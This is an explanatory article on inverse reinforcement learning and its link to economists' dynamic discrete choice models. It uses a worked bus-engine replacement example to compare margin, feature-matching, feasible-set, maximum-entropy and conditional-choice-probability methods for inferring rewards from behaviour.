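# Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Markov Decision Processes and the Inference of Human Preferences

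## Inferring a reward from choices in a Markov decision process

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Given a record of the agent's behaviour, an observer looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The agent whose choices are recorded is called the demonstrator, and might be a driver, a helicopter pilot, a household or a machine.

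Researchers in artificial intelligence and economics both work on this problem. In artificial intelligence, it goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and the first algorithms followed two years later. Economists have estimated the utilities of forward-looking people from their choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they began independently and arrived at much the same mathematics. Both fields describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process.

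### The decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a choice that someone faces repeatedly. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model p(s'|s,a), which gives the probability that the next state is s'. This probability depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t periods from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten periods away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward today.

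For example, suppose the owner of a bus engine chooses each period whether to keep it or replace it. The engine is either new or worn. If the owner keeps a new engine, it becomes worn by the next period with probability 0.5. If the owner keeps a worn engine, it stays worn. Replacing either kind gives a new engine next period. The reward is 0 for keeping a new engine, −1 for keeping a worn one (it burns more fuel and breaks down) and −2 for replacing. The discount factor is 0.9.

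A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V_π(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s onwards when the owner follows π, and V(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach. It helps to have a second quantity, the action value Q(s,a), which is what the owner can expect from taking action a now and choosing well ever after:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s')

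V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

Together these two lines form the Bellman equation. V appears on both sides, so we can solve for it iteratively by starting with any guess for V, computing Q from it, taking the maximum over actions to get a new V, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution.

For the engine, the solution is V(new) ≈ −6.21 and V(worn) ≈ −7.59, and the best policy is to keep a new engine and replace a worn one. Keeping a worn engine for one more period and then behaving optimally is worth −7.83, only 0.24 less than replacing it at once.

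### Softmax choice

An owner like this would be very easy to predict and doesn't resemble anyone in a real data set. Real owners in the same recorded state sometimes keep and sometimes replace, and a model in which each state has one right action gives probability zero to a single exception. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy. The usual remedy in both fields is softmax choice, also known as logit or Boltzmann choice:

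π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_{a'} exp(Q(s,a')/σ)

Better actions are more likely, and actions of nearly equal value are nearly equally likely. As the noise scale σ shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one, and as σ grows, the choice becomes close to uniformly random.

The action values have to change too. A demonstrator who will choose by softmax next period should not value next period as if the choice there were perfect. The equation for Q stays as it was, but a smoother expression replaces the maximum:

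V(s) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

This is the soft Bellman equation. It also has a single solution, found by the same repeated substitution, which tends to the ordinary V as σ goes to zero.

Where does the logarithm come from? Machine learning and economics give different accounts.

In machine learning, the demonstrator is assumed to value randomness. Each period's reward includes a bonus of σ times the entropy of the policy in that state, H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The demonstrator therefore chooses the probabilities that maximise Σ_a π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s)]. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, makes log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a)/σ plus a constant, which is the softmax rule. Substituting that rule into the sum gives the log expression for V.

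The economists' demonstrator has no such taste and always takes the best action, but the observer can't see part of the reward. The full reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where the demonstrator sees the shock ε(a) and the observer doesn't. The shock might reflect a mechanic being free that week or a supplier offering a discount. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale σ, then the probability that a given action is best is exactly the softmax probability, and the expected value of the best action is exactly σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

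The two accounts agree term by term. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) compares their equations for σ = 1 and shows that the same reward and discount factor lead to the same Q and policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result as a theorem and concludes that no record of states, actions and next states could distinguish the two accounts. Shocks with a nonzero mean would only add a constant to every value, which does not change the choice probabilities. The same log expression appears in models of travel. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on routes and daily activities, describes it as an expected maximum utility in one tradition and a soft value in the other.

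The theorem depends on the Gumbel distribution and on shocks that do not carry over from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions as restrictive and motivated by computational convenience. They also doubt that people have a taste for randomness, since it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. So softmax is a convenient first model of human choice, but people depart from it in ways that can make the inferred reward wrong. An observer who only wants to predict the owner's choices under softmax can use either reading. The choice of reading matters when someone asks how well off the owner is, because in the economists' account the shocks actually make the owner better or worse off.

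Multiplying every reward and σ by the same positive number leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that data on choices therefore cannot separate the scale of the reward from the scale of the noise, so researchers usually fix σ = 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. The engine example does the same.

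### Solving the engine problem

With two states, the soft Bellman equation comes down to a single unknown. Write d for V(new) − V(worn), the advantage of having a new engine. In the new state, keeping beats replacing by 2 − 0.45d: it saves the replacement cost of 2 but leaves a 50% risk of a worn engine next period. In the worn state keeping beats replacing by 1 − 0.9d. Putting these differences into the log expression gives

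d = log(1 + exp(2 − 0.45d)) − log(1 + exp(1 − 0.9d))

and the solution is d ≈ 0.998. From there everything else follows, with V(new) ≈ −2.57 and V(worn) ≈ −3.57.

| Engine | Action | Reward | Action value Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0 | −2.76 | 82.5% |
| New | Replace | −2 | −4.31 | 17.5% |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | −4.21 | 52.5% |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | −4.31 | 47.5% |

In the third row, the softmax owner keeps a worn engine slightly more often than not, while the perfectly optimal owner, with the same rewards, always replaces it. Q itself favours keeping for the softmax owner, so the difference isn't just noise around the optimal choice.

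Replacing a worn engine costs 1 more today than keeping it and guarantees a new engine tomorrow, which is worth 0.9d. For the optimal owner, d is 1.38, so the benefit is 1.24, which exceeds the cost. For the softmax owner, d is only about 1.00, and a benefit of 0.90 doesn't cover the cost. The advantage of a new engine is smaller for this owner because the choice between keeping and replacing a worn one is so close. In the economists' account, when a choice is close, the owner can follow the shocks in either direction and lose little. That flexibility adds 0.64 to the value of the worn state above its best Q and only 0.19 to the value of the new state.

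### What Ng and Russell asked

The discussion so far has covered the forward problem of deriving behaviour from rewards. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. The observer knows the states, the actions and, in the basic version, the transition model and γ, but not the reward function r. The observer may have the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the given policy or trajectories.

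Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was apprenticeship, in which a machine could acquire a skill by watching someone who has it. This is attractive when nobody can write down the reward. Rawat and Rust borrow the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where reinforcement learning by itself offers no guidance on what to reward. The other use was to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising, when the reward itself is what the researcher wants to know.

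These uses require different things, and researchers have pursued them separately. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) observed that some work tried to characterise the possible rewards, while most of the recent algorithms aimed less to find the true reward than to recover a policy close to the demonstrated one. Someone who only wants the policy may not need a reward. The simplest form of imitation learning uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state, without assuming that the demonstrator is pursuing anything.

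Ng and Russell argue for inferring the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", aphrase quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Arora and Doshi, crediting Russell, explain why the reward is transferable. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, but the reward still applies and only the policy has to be recomputed.

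In the engine example, suppose a better manufacturer reduces the probability that a new engine wears out from 0.5 to 0.1. Someone who had copied the owner's habits would still predict that the owner keeps worn engines 52.5% of the time. With knowledge of the rewards, they could solve the soft Bellman equation again and predict about 42%, because a replacement now lasts longer and is more worthwhile. The predicted probability of keeping a new engine would rise from 82.5% to about 87%.

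The argument assumes that the observer has found the right reward, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest example, a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

### Features and linear rewards

The engine has four state-action pairs, so its reward function is a list of four numbers. A city's road network would need a list with an entry for every road at every junction, and no data set would fill it. Researchers therefore usually describe the reward with features, which are known functions φ_k(s,a) of the state and action, such as the length of a road or whether it has a toll. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

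r(s,a) = w_1 φ_1(s,a) + … + w_K φ_K(s,a)

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that their expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. They used driving as an example of a task in which it is hard to say exactly how the different aims trade off. The engine's reward can be written with just two features. The feature φ_1 is 1 when the owner keeps a worn engine, φ_2 is 1 when the owner replaces the engine, and each is 0 otherwise. Their weights are −1 and −2, respectively.

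Linearity has a useful consequence. Define the discounted feature count of a policy as the expected discounted total of a feature when the demonstrator follows it:

μ_k(π) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t φ_k(s_t,a_t)]

The value of the policy is then the weighted sum of the counts, V_π = Σ_k w_k μ_k(π). For given weights, the policy's expected reward depends only on these K counts. An observer can estimate the counts without knowing the weights by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories.

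Starting with a new engine, the softmax owner has a discounted count of 2.17 for keeping a worn engine and 2.99 for replacing. The value is −1 × 2.17 − 2 × 2.99, or about −8.15. The optimal owner's counts are 0 and 3.10, for a value of −6.21. (The softmax owner's V(new) of −2.57 is higher than either figure because it also includes 5.58 of discounted entropy or, in the economists' account, of shocks that went the owner's way.)

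### From frequencies back to rewards

Suppose the observer has watched long enough to know the two frequencies, 82.5% and 52.5%, also knows the transition model, γ and σ, and wants to infer the rewards. Under softmax with σ = 1, the log odds of keeping against replacing equal the difference between the two action values, not the difference between their immediate rewards. The log odds are 1.55 for a new engine and 0.10 for a worn one.

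If γ were zero, these would be the differences in reward, and the problem would reduce to the ordinary logit model that economists fit to one-off choices. But the true differences in reward are 2 and 1. An observer who assumed γ was zero would conclude that running a worn engine is almost as bad as paying for a new one, when it costs half as much. The owner replaces the engine that often because a replacement also improves next period's engine.

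The missing terms are 0.45 and 0.90, the discounted future advantage of replacing in each state. To add them back, the observer needs V, which depends on the rewards the observer is trying to find.

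## Methods that assume an optimal demonstrator

The observer can escape this circularity by using the policy. An observer who knows what the demonstrator does in every state can calculate how often each state will occur in future, and can therefore write V as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The earliest methods add the strong assumption that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In the engine example, this means the owner always keeps a new engine and always replaces a worn one.

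### Optimality as a set of linear inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts by describing every reward that makes the observed policy optimal. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy and r_π the list of rewards it earns in each state. The value of the policy satisfies V_π = r_π + γP_π V_π, so

V_π = (I − γP_π)^{-1} r_π

which is linear in the reward. The policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state improves on it:

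V_π(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V_π(s') for every s and a

If these inequalities hold, V_π solves the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal. If one of them fails, the demonstrator could do better by switching to the action in that inequality. Substituting the first formula into the second gives linear inequalities in the reward, one for each action that the demonstrator doesn't take.

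Ng and Russell worked with rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate reward then cancels, and the condition becomes (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^{-1} R ≥ 0 for every action a. Oh derives it from the Bellman equation in the same way in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The engine example requires the more general version, because rewards that depend only on the state cannot include the cost of replacement. Without that cost, an owner who preferred new engines would replace them all and an owner who preferred worn ones would replace none, so only constant state rewards fit the observed policy.

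Suppose instead that keeping a new engine costs 0, keeping a worn one costs m and replacing either costs c. The inequality for the new engine holds whenever c is at least zero. The inequality for the worn engine is m ≥ 0.38c, so an observer who knows the whole policy learns that keeping a worn engine costs at least 38% as much as replacing it. The true figure is 50%, but 500% would fit the policy equally well.

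Setting m = c = 0 would also satisfy the system, because a reward of zero turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0 in any MDP.

### Choosing a reward by its margin

Ng and Russell addressed this problem by preferring rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, the margin is the value of the demonstrated action minus the value of the next-best one. Their linear program maximises the sum of these margins, minus a penalty λ Σ|r| on the size of the rewards. To keep the problem linear, it represents each margin with an extra variable that can be no larger than the gap between the demonstrated action's value and that of any other action. The program also caps the size of each reward, because otherwise the margins could grow without limit.

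For the engine, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a small λ, the program returns +1 for each of the two things the owner does and −1 for each of the two things the owner doesn't do. It therefore assigns +1 to replacing a worn engine, when the true reward is −2. As λ increases, the rewards drop to zero one after another, and above λ ≈ 1.31 they are all zero. The owner's behaviour gives no reason to choose one value of λ over another.

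### Matching feature counts

Does it matter that the reward is wrong? For someone who only wants a machine to perform as well as the demonstrator, Abbeel and Ng showed that it need not. Their algorithm takes the demonstrator's discounted feature counts μ_E and looks for a policy with nearly the same counts:

1. Pick any policy and compute its counts.
2. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
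3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for the reward w·φ, compute its counts, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The second step is the same calculation that a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points. A simpler version of the algorithm replaces this step with a projection.

In the engine example, with one feature for keeping a worn engine and one for replacing, the demonstrator's counts are (0, 3.10). The algorithm starts with the policy that never replaces, whose counts are (8.18, 0). The first weights point from those counts towards the demonstrator's, so they are negative for keeping a worn engine and positive for replacing. The best policy for these weights replaces every period, with counts (0, 10). This is more often than the demonstrator replaces, and the next weights are proportional to (−3.38, −2.77). The best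 policy now keeps new engines and replaces worn ones. Its counts equal the demonstrator's, so the algorithm stops. The policy is exactly right, but the weights make running a worn engine 22% more expensive than replacing it, when it actually costs half as much.

The reason this works takes two lines. For any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and any policy π whose counts lie within ε of the demonstrator's,

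|V_π − V_E| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for every such w, including the true one, so the learner does not need to identify it.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on its list falls short of the demonstrator by at most ε under the true reward. A designer can pick a policy by inspection or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), where k is the number of features. They also show that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) recorded trajectories are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Neither bound depends on the number of states. The bounds are conservative, though. Even for the engine's two features, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second bound is about 1,750 trajectories.

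In their experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer trajectories. On a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of them rewarding, it came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, while directly copying the demonstrator's actions took many more.

One of them also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. The learned policies reproduced all five. In the "nice" style, for example, the driver's count for the right lane was 0.598 and the learned policy's was 0.604. The weights are harder to interpret. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, and the algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The driver had entered neither lane, so the demonstration contained no evidence for that difference.

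### Larger margins and noisy demonstrators

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich changed what counts as a sufficient margin in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). Asking the demonstrator to beat every alternative by the same amount makes little sense when some alternatives are almost identical to the demonstration. They require

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) − ξ for every policy π

where L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator avoided. The slack ξ allows some violation at a price, and the method minimises the length of w plus that price. A policy that replaces one engine early only has to lose by a little, and a policy that never replaces has to lose by a lot. The zero reward no longer comes free, because without slack it would need 0 ≥ L(π). There are far too many policies to list, but if L adds up over steps, a planner can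 find the worst violation by solving one ordinary MDP with L added to the reward.

These methods fail when the demonstrator is noisy. The softmax owner, for example, keeps worn engines 52.5% of the time. The feature counts that policies can reach from a new engine fill a triangle with corners at (8.18, 0), (0, 3.10) and (0, 10). For any non-zero weights, the best policies have feature counts on the edge of this triangle. The softmax owner's counts, (2.17, 2.99), lie inside it, so the only linear reward that makes this owner optimal is zero.

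Treating the more frequent action in each state as the intended one would be worse, because it would rule out the true reward. This owner keeps both kinds of engine more often than not, so an observer would conclude that never replacing an engine is optimal and that running a worn engine costs at most 38% as much as replacing it.

Slack prevents the outright contradiction. Ng and Russell's version for large state spaces similarly uses a soft penalty when no allowed reward makes the policy optimal, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). But a penalty has to be tuned, and it doesn't specify which mistakes are likely. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds when the demonstrations are noisy, because it doesn't assume optimality. However, a learner who matches the softmax owner's counts also matches the owner's value of −8.15, when −6.21 was available. The entropy methods in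 the next section treat the frequency of mistakes as evidence about the reward.

### The whole feasible set and its centre

Margins pick a single reward and hide how many others would have fitted. More recent work describes the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write every member of it as

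r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s') + A(s,a)

Here V can be any list of numbers, one per state, and A is zero for demonstrated actions and zero or negative for the rest. V is the optimal value function for that reward, and A is what the demonstrator would lose by taking the action once. Changing only V is potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged. For the true engine reward, A is −1.38 for replacing a new engine and −0.24 for keeping a worn one, but an observer of optimal behaviour can infer only that neither is positive. If the demonstrator chooses actions by softmax with a known noise scale, the choice frequencies determine A exactly, leaving only V free. The feasible set is therefore smaller with this noise, although the same noise makes a margin method fail.

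A planner in a new environment has to choose which reward in the set to use. Lazzati and Metelli class the margins used by Ng and Russell and by Ratliff as heuristics, justified mainly when the aim is to imitate. Choosing an arbitrary reward is optimistic, and guarding against the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli favour the policy with the highest average value over the set. Because value is linear in the reward, this is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid.

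The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They instead bound V and A so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume of rewards. The centroid is then easy to derive when the demonstrator visits every state. V averages to zero because its range is symmetric around zero, and A averages to the same negative number for every action the demonstrator avoided. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others. In a state the demonstrator never visits, every action gets 1 divided by the number of actions, because each is equally likely to be optimal.

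Apart from scale, the centroid matches the result of Ng and Russell's program for the engine. Computing it needs no transition model and very little data, because one visit to a state shows which action a deterministic demonstrator takes there. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, four ten-period records of the engine are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% probability.

Their simulations used 10-by-10 grids in which the demonstrator walked a short way and stopped. They then reversed the effect of every movement action and, in some runs, put certain cells off limits. Planning with the centroid in these changed grids produced a policy much like the one whose visits and actions most closely matched the demonstrator's. They describe this as an attempt to replay the demonstrated actions. These are illustrations on small grids with the demonstrator's policy fully known, and they don't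 measure how well the new policy performs under a hidden true reward.

The engine example suggests that the centroid can work badly when the transition model changes. Suppose a new engine always wears out after one period. Under the true rewards, replacement is no longer worth its cost, and the best policy is to keep a worn engine forever. But the centroid still gives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated action, so the planner keeps replacing engines because the old policy earns the maximum of 1 every period. The planner will also repeat the old policy after any other change in the transition model if the demonstrator visited every state and no new constraint blocks the old actions.

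The centroid of the rewards that fit a softmax demonstrator is log π(a|s), and it has a similar problem. Rawat and Rust describe it as a trivial estimator that fits behaviour perfectly without being the true reward. With log π as the reward, the soft Bellman equation has the solution V = 0 under any transition model. An observer who used it to predict how the softmax owner would respond to longer-lasting engines would therefore predict no change, the same prediction they would get by copying the observed policy.

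### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

Other demonstrators can provide more information, even if all of them are flawed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator k a declared bound ε_k on how far that demonstrator's value falls short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their bound. This condition is still linear. It holds if there are numbers v(s) that satisfy v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state and action, and whose average over starting states exceeds each demonstrator's value by no more than ε_k. The inequality ensures that v(s) is at least the best achievable value from s. With one demonstrator and a bound of zero, the condition is Ng and Russell's for the states the demonstrator visits.

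Kim and colleagues fix the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to 1. For the noisy engine owner, it is simpler to fix the replacement cost at its true value of 2 and ask which running costs for a worn engine remain possible when the owner starts with a new engine.

| Declared bound on the softmax owner's loss | Running costs that remain feasible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
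| 2 | 0.66 to 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| 1 | none |

The true running cost is 1 and the owner's true loss is 1.94. A bound of 2 on the loss gives a narrow, correct range, with an upper limit that cannot be inferred from the perfect owner's behaviour. A bound of 1.5 gives an even narrower range, but it is wrong because the true loss exceeds the bound.

Kim and colleagues rule out this error with a consistency assumption, which requires that no declared bound exclude a reward in the target set. Under this assumption, each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set. They then prove two results on how close the feasible set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would give. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to behave almost optimally. The second instead requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, there be a demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out. That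 demonstrator must already be close to their declared bound under some correct reward, so that changing the reward towards the wrong one pushes them over it. The bounds therefore can't be loose, and the observer has to know fairly precisely how suboptimal each demonstrator is.

They tested the second result on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score measured how suboptimal the truly optimal policy was under the inferred reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy baseline, which fits one probabilistic model to the pooled demonstrations, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because pooling makes common behaviour look rewarding and the demonstrators commonly ignored the portals.

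A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each demonstrator was competent in one tool. With one demonstrator, the trained model ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one in 64% of comparisons, and with five it did so in 75%. The baseline averaged 32%, worse than a constant reward would do.

The feasible set still includes constant rewards, just as Ng and Russell's included zero. To avoid them, Kim and colleagues also maximise a margin, choosing the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a deliberately poor baseline policy. They acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring the result's performance on validation data.

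## Likelihood methods when the transition model is known

Kim and colleagues' method needs a number for how badly each demonstrator performs. Likelihood methods instead make an assumption about which mistakes people make. Under softmax choice, people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so the engine owner's 82.5% and 52.5% are evidence about how close in value the options were in each decision. The observer looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

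### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues derived softmax choice in 2010 instead of assuming it. Like Abbeel and Ng, they wanted a policy whose discounted feature counts μ(π) equal the demonstrator's counts μ_E. Only one stationary policy matches the counts for the softmax engine owner, but on a road network with thousands of junctions and a handful of features, a great many usually do. Ziebart and colleagues pick the most random of these, because any other choice would commit the observer to patterns that the data don't support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second justification. If an adversary could choose the true behaviour from everything consistent with the counts, this policy would minimise the observer's expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

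Their measure of randomness is the causal entropy, the discounted total of the policy's entropy in each state the demonstrator passes through:

H(π) = E_π[−Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)]

The problem is to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E. The standard technique attaches a multiplier w_k to each count and works with the Lagrangian

Λ(π,w) = H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E)

For fixed w, the term w·μ_E is a constant. The rest, H(π) + w·μ(π), is the expected discounted total of the reward w·φ plus an entropy bonus with σ = 1. Maximising it is the forward problem that the soft Bellman equation solves, so the best policy is softmax choice with reward w·φ, and the maximum is V_w(s_0), the soft value of the starting state. The multipliers w are therefore reward weights, and the observer finds them by minimising V_w(s_0) − w·μ_E over w.

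Maximum likelihood leads to the same place. Under softmax choice with σ = 1, the log probability of an action is its Q minus V, so

log π_w(a_t|s_t) = w·φ(s_t,a_t) + γ E[V_w(s_{t+1})] − V_w(s_t)

Multiply each period's term by γ^t, add the terms up and average over demonstrations. Every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, leaving

L(w) = w·μ_E − V_w(s_0)

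∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(π_w)

The first line is the previous objective with its sign reversed. The second is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones, so the likelihood is highest exactly where the counts match. V_w(s_0) is the maximum of a family of functions linear in w, so it is convex and L is concave. Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation requires the demonstrator's next states to occur as often as the transition model predicts, which is only approximately true in a small data set. They also note that the factor γ^t makes this a discounted likelihood, in which later choices count for less. The derivation extends to a non-linear reward, such as a neural network, with the gradient of the reward replacing the features. The entropy argument no longer applies in that case, but Gleave and Toyer report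 that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### One gradient step on the engine

Each iteration of the algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the feature counts of the resulting policy, and moves the weights by a step size α times the gradient. If the observer starts with a new engine and both weights at zero, all actions have the same value, so the predicted owner chooses each with probability 1/2 in every period.

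| Feature | Observed count | Predicted count | Gradient | Weight after one step (α = 0.1) | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a worn engine | 2.17 | 1.45 | +0.72 | +0.07 | −1 |
| Replace | 2.99 | 5.00 | −2.01 | −0.20 | −2 |

After the first step, the replacement weight has moved in the right direction, but the other weight has moved in the wrong direction, which implies that the owner likes running a worn engine.

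The coin-flipping owner replaces so often that the engine is worn for only 2.90 of the 10 discounted periods, compared with 4.13 for the real owner. The real owner therefore keeps a worn engine more often mainly because the engine is worn more often. At this point a small reward for keeping worn engines makes the data more probable, because the model has no other quick way to produce the missing worn engines. As the replacement cost grows, worn engines become more common in the model too, and the gradient changes sign. With α = 0.1, the weight on keeping a worn engine rises for two steps, starts to fall on the third, is back to about zero after five, and then continues down towards −1. L rises from −6.93 at zero weights to −5.58 at the true ones.

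An observer who stopped after two or three gradient steps would get the sign of a preference wrong. Each component of the gradient gives the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but the features of an MDP are linked through the states that the policy visits.

### Why the entropy of whole paths favours risk

In their 2008 work on taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues had used a different measure, the entropy of the distribution over whole paths of states and actions. Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. If the transitions are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero and the two methods agree. If they are random, maximising path entropy rewards the demonstrator for choosing actions with uncertain outcomes.

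The resulting model gives each path a probability proportional to the probability of its chance events times exp(total reward). Suppose an owner can pay 1 for a reliable repair or try a cheap one that costs nothing half the time and 4 the other half. The cheap repair costs 2 on average, so a softmax owner with σ = 1 chooses it 27% of the time. In the path model, the reliable repair has weight e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 and the cheap one has 0.5 × e^0 + 0.5 × e^(−4) ≈ 0.51, so the model predicts that the owner will choose the cheap repair 58% of the time. The path where the cheap repair costs nothing has a weight of 0.5 however much failure costs, so the prediction never falls below 57.6%. An observer using this model could therefore find no failure cost that explains the owner's 27%.

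Because the model treats chance events as if the owner could influence them, it also implies that the cheap repair fails only 1.8% of the time when the owner tries it, rather than the true 50%.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the original argument for random transitions as heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one. They prove that, among all distributions that match the feature counts, the path model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected difference in log probability) from the distribution the transition probabilities alone would produce. They also found that the published algorithms for the path model computed the predicted counts only approximately, and that an exact algorithm recovered rewards better in their experiments. The path model can still change the odds of a chance event, however,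 as it does for the cheap repair, so causal entropy is the safer choice when demonstrators face uncertainty they cannot control.

### The economists' estimators

Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks. Both use the soft Bellman equation and can fit the weights by maximum likelihood. However, economists usually count every observation equally instead of discounting later ones, so the two estimates can differ in a finite sample, although both approach the true weights if the model is right. Economists also often estimate the transition probabilities in the same likelihood, and they have worked for decades on reducing the computation required.

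Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which he devised for a study of bus engines, has the same structure as the entropy algorithm. An outer loop searches over weights, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial value. The algorithm makes full use of the model, so its estimates are as precise as maximum likelihood allows. The inner loop takes most of the computing time. Newton's method is the fast way to solve it, but each step takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states. An alternative by Su and Judd treats the action values as extra unknowns and imposes the Bellman equation as a constraint. Rawat and Rust report that the two approaches are comparably fast when both use Newton's method.

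Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the observer can avoid solving the MDP repeatedly. Their conditional choice probability (CCP) estimator first estimates the policy from the observed frequencies and then, like Ng and Russell's method, uses it to write V in terms of the unknown rewards. If the reward is linear, the observer solves one linear system per feature and one more for the entropy term, each only once, and then estimates the weights with an ordinary logit model.

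For the engine, the observer compares keeping with replacing in each state, assuming that the owner follows the observed policy afterwards. Keeping a new engine leads to 0.26 more discounted keeps of a worn engine, 0.85 fewer replacements and 0.11 more discounted entropy. The corresponding numbers for a worn engine are 1.53, 0.70 and 0.23. Setting the value of these differences equal to the observed log odds gives

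1.55 = 0.26 w_1 − 0.85 w_2 + 0.11

0.10 = 1.53 w_1 − 0.70 w_2 + 0.23

and the solution is w_1 = −1 and w_2 = −2. The gradient method needs many steps to reach the same weights.

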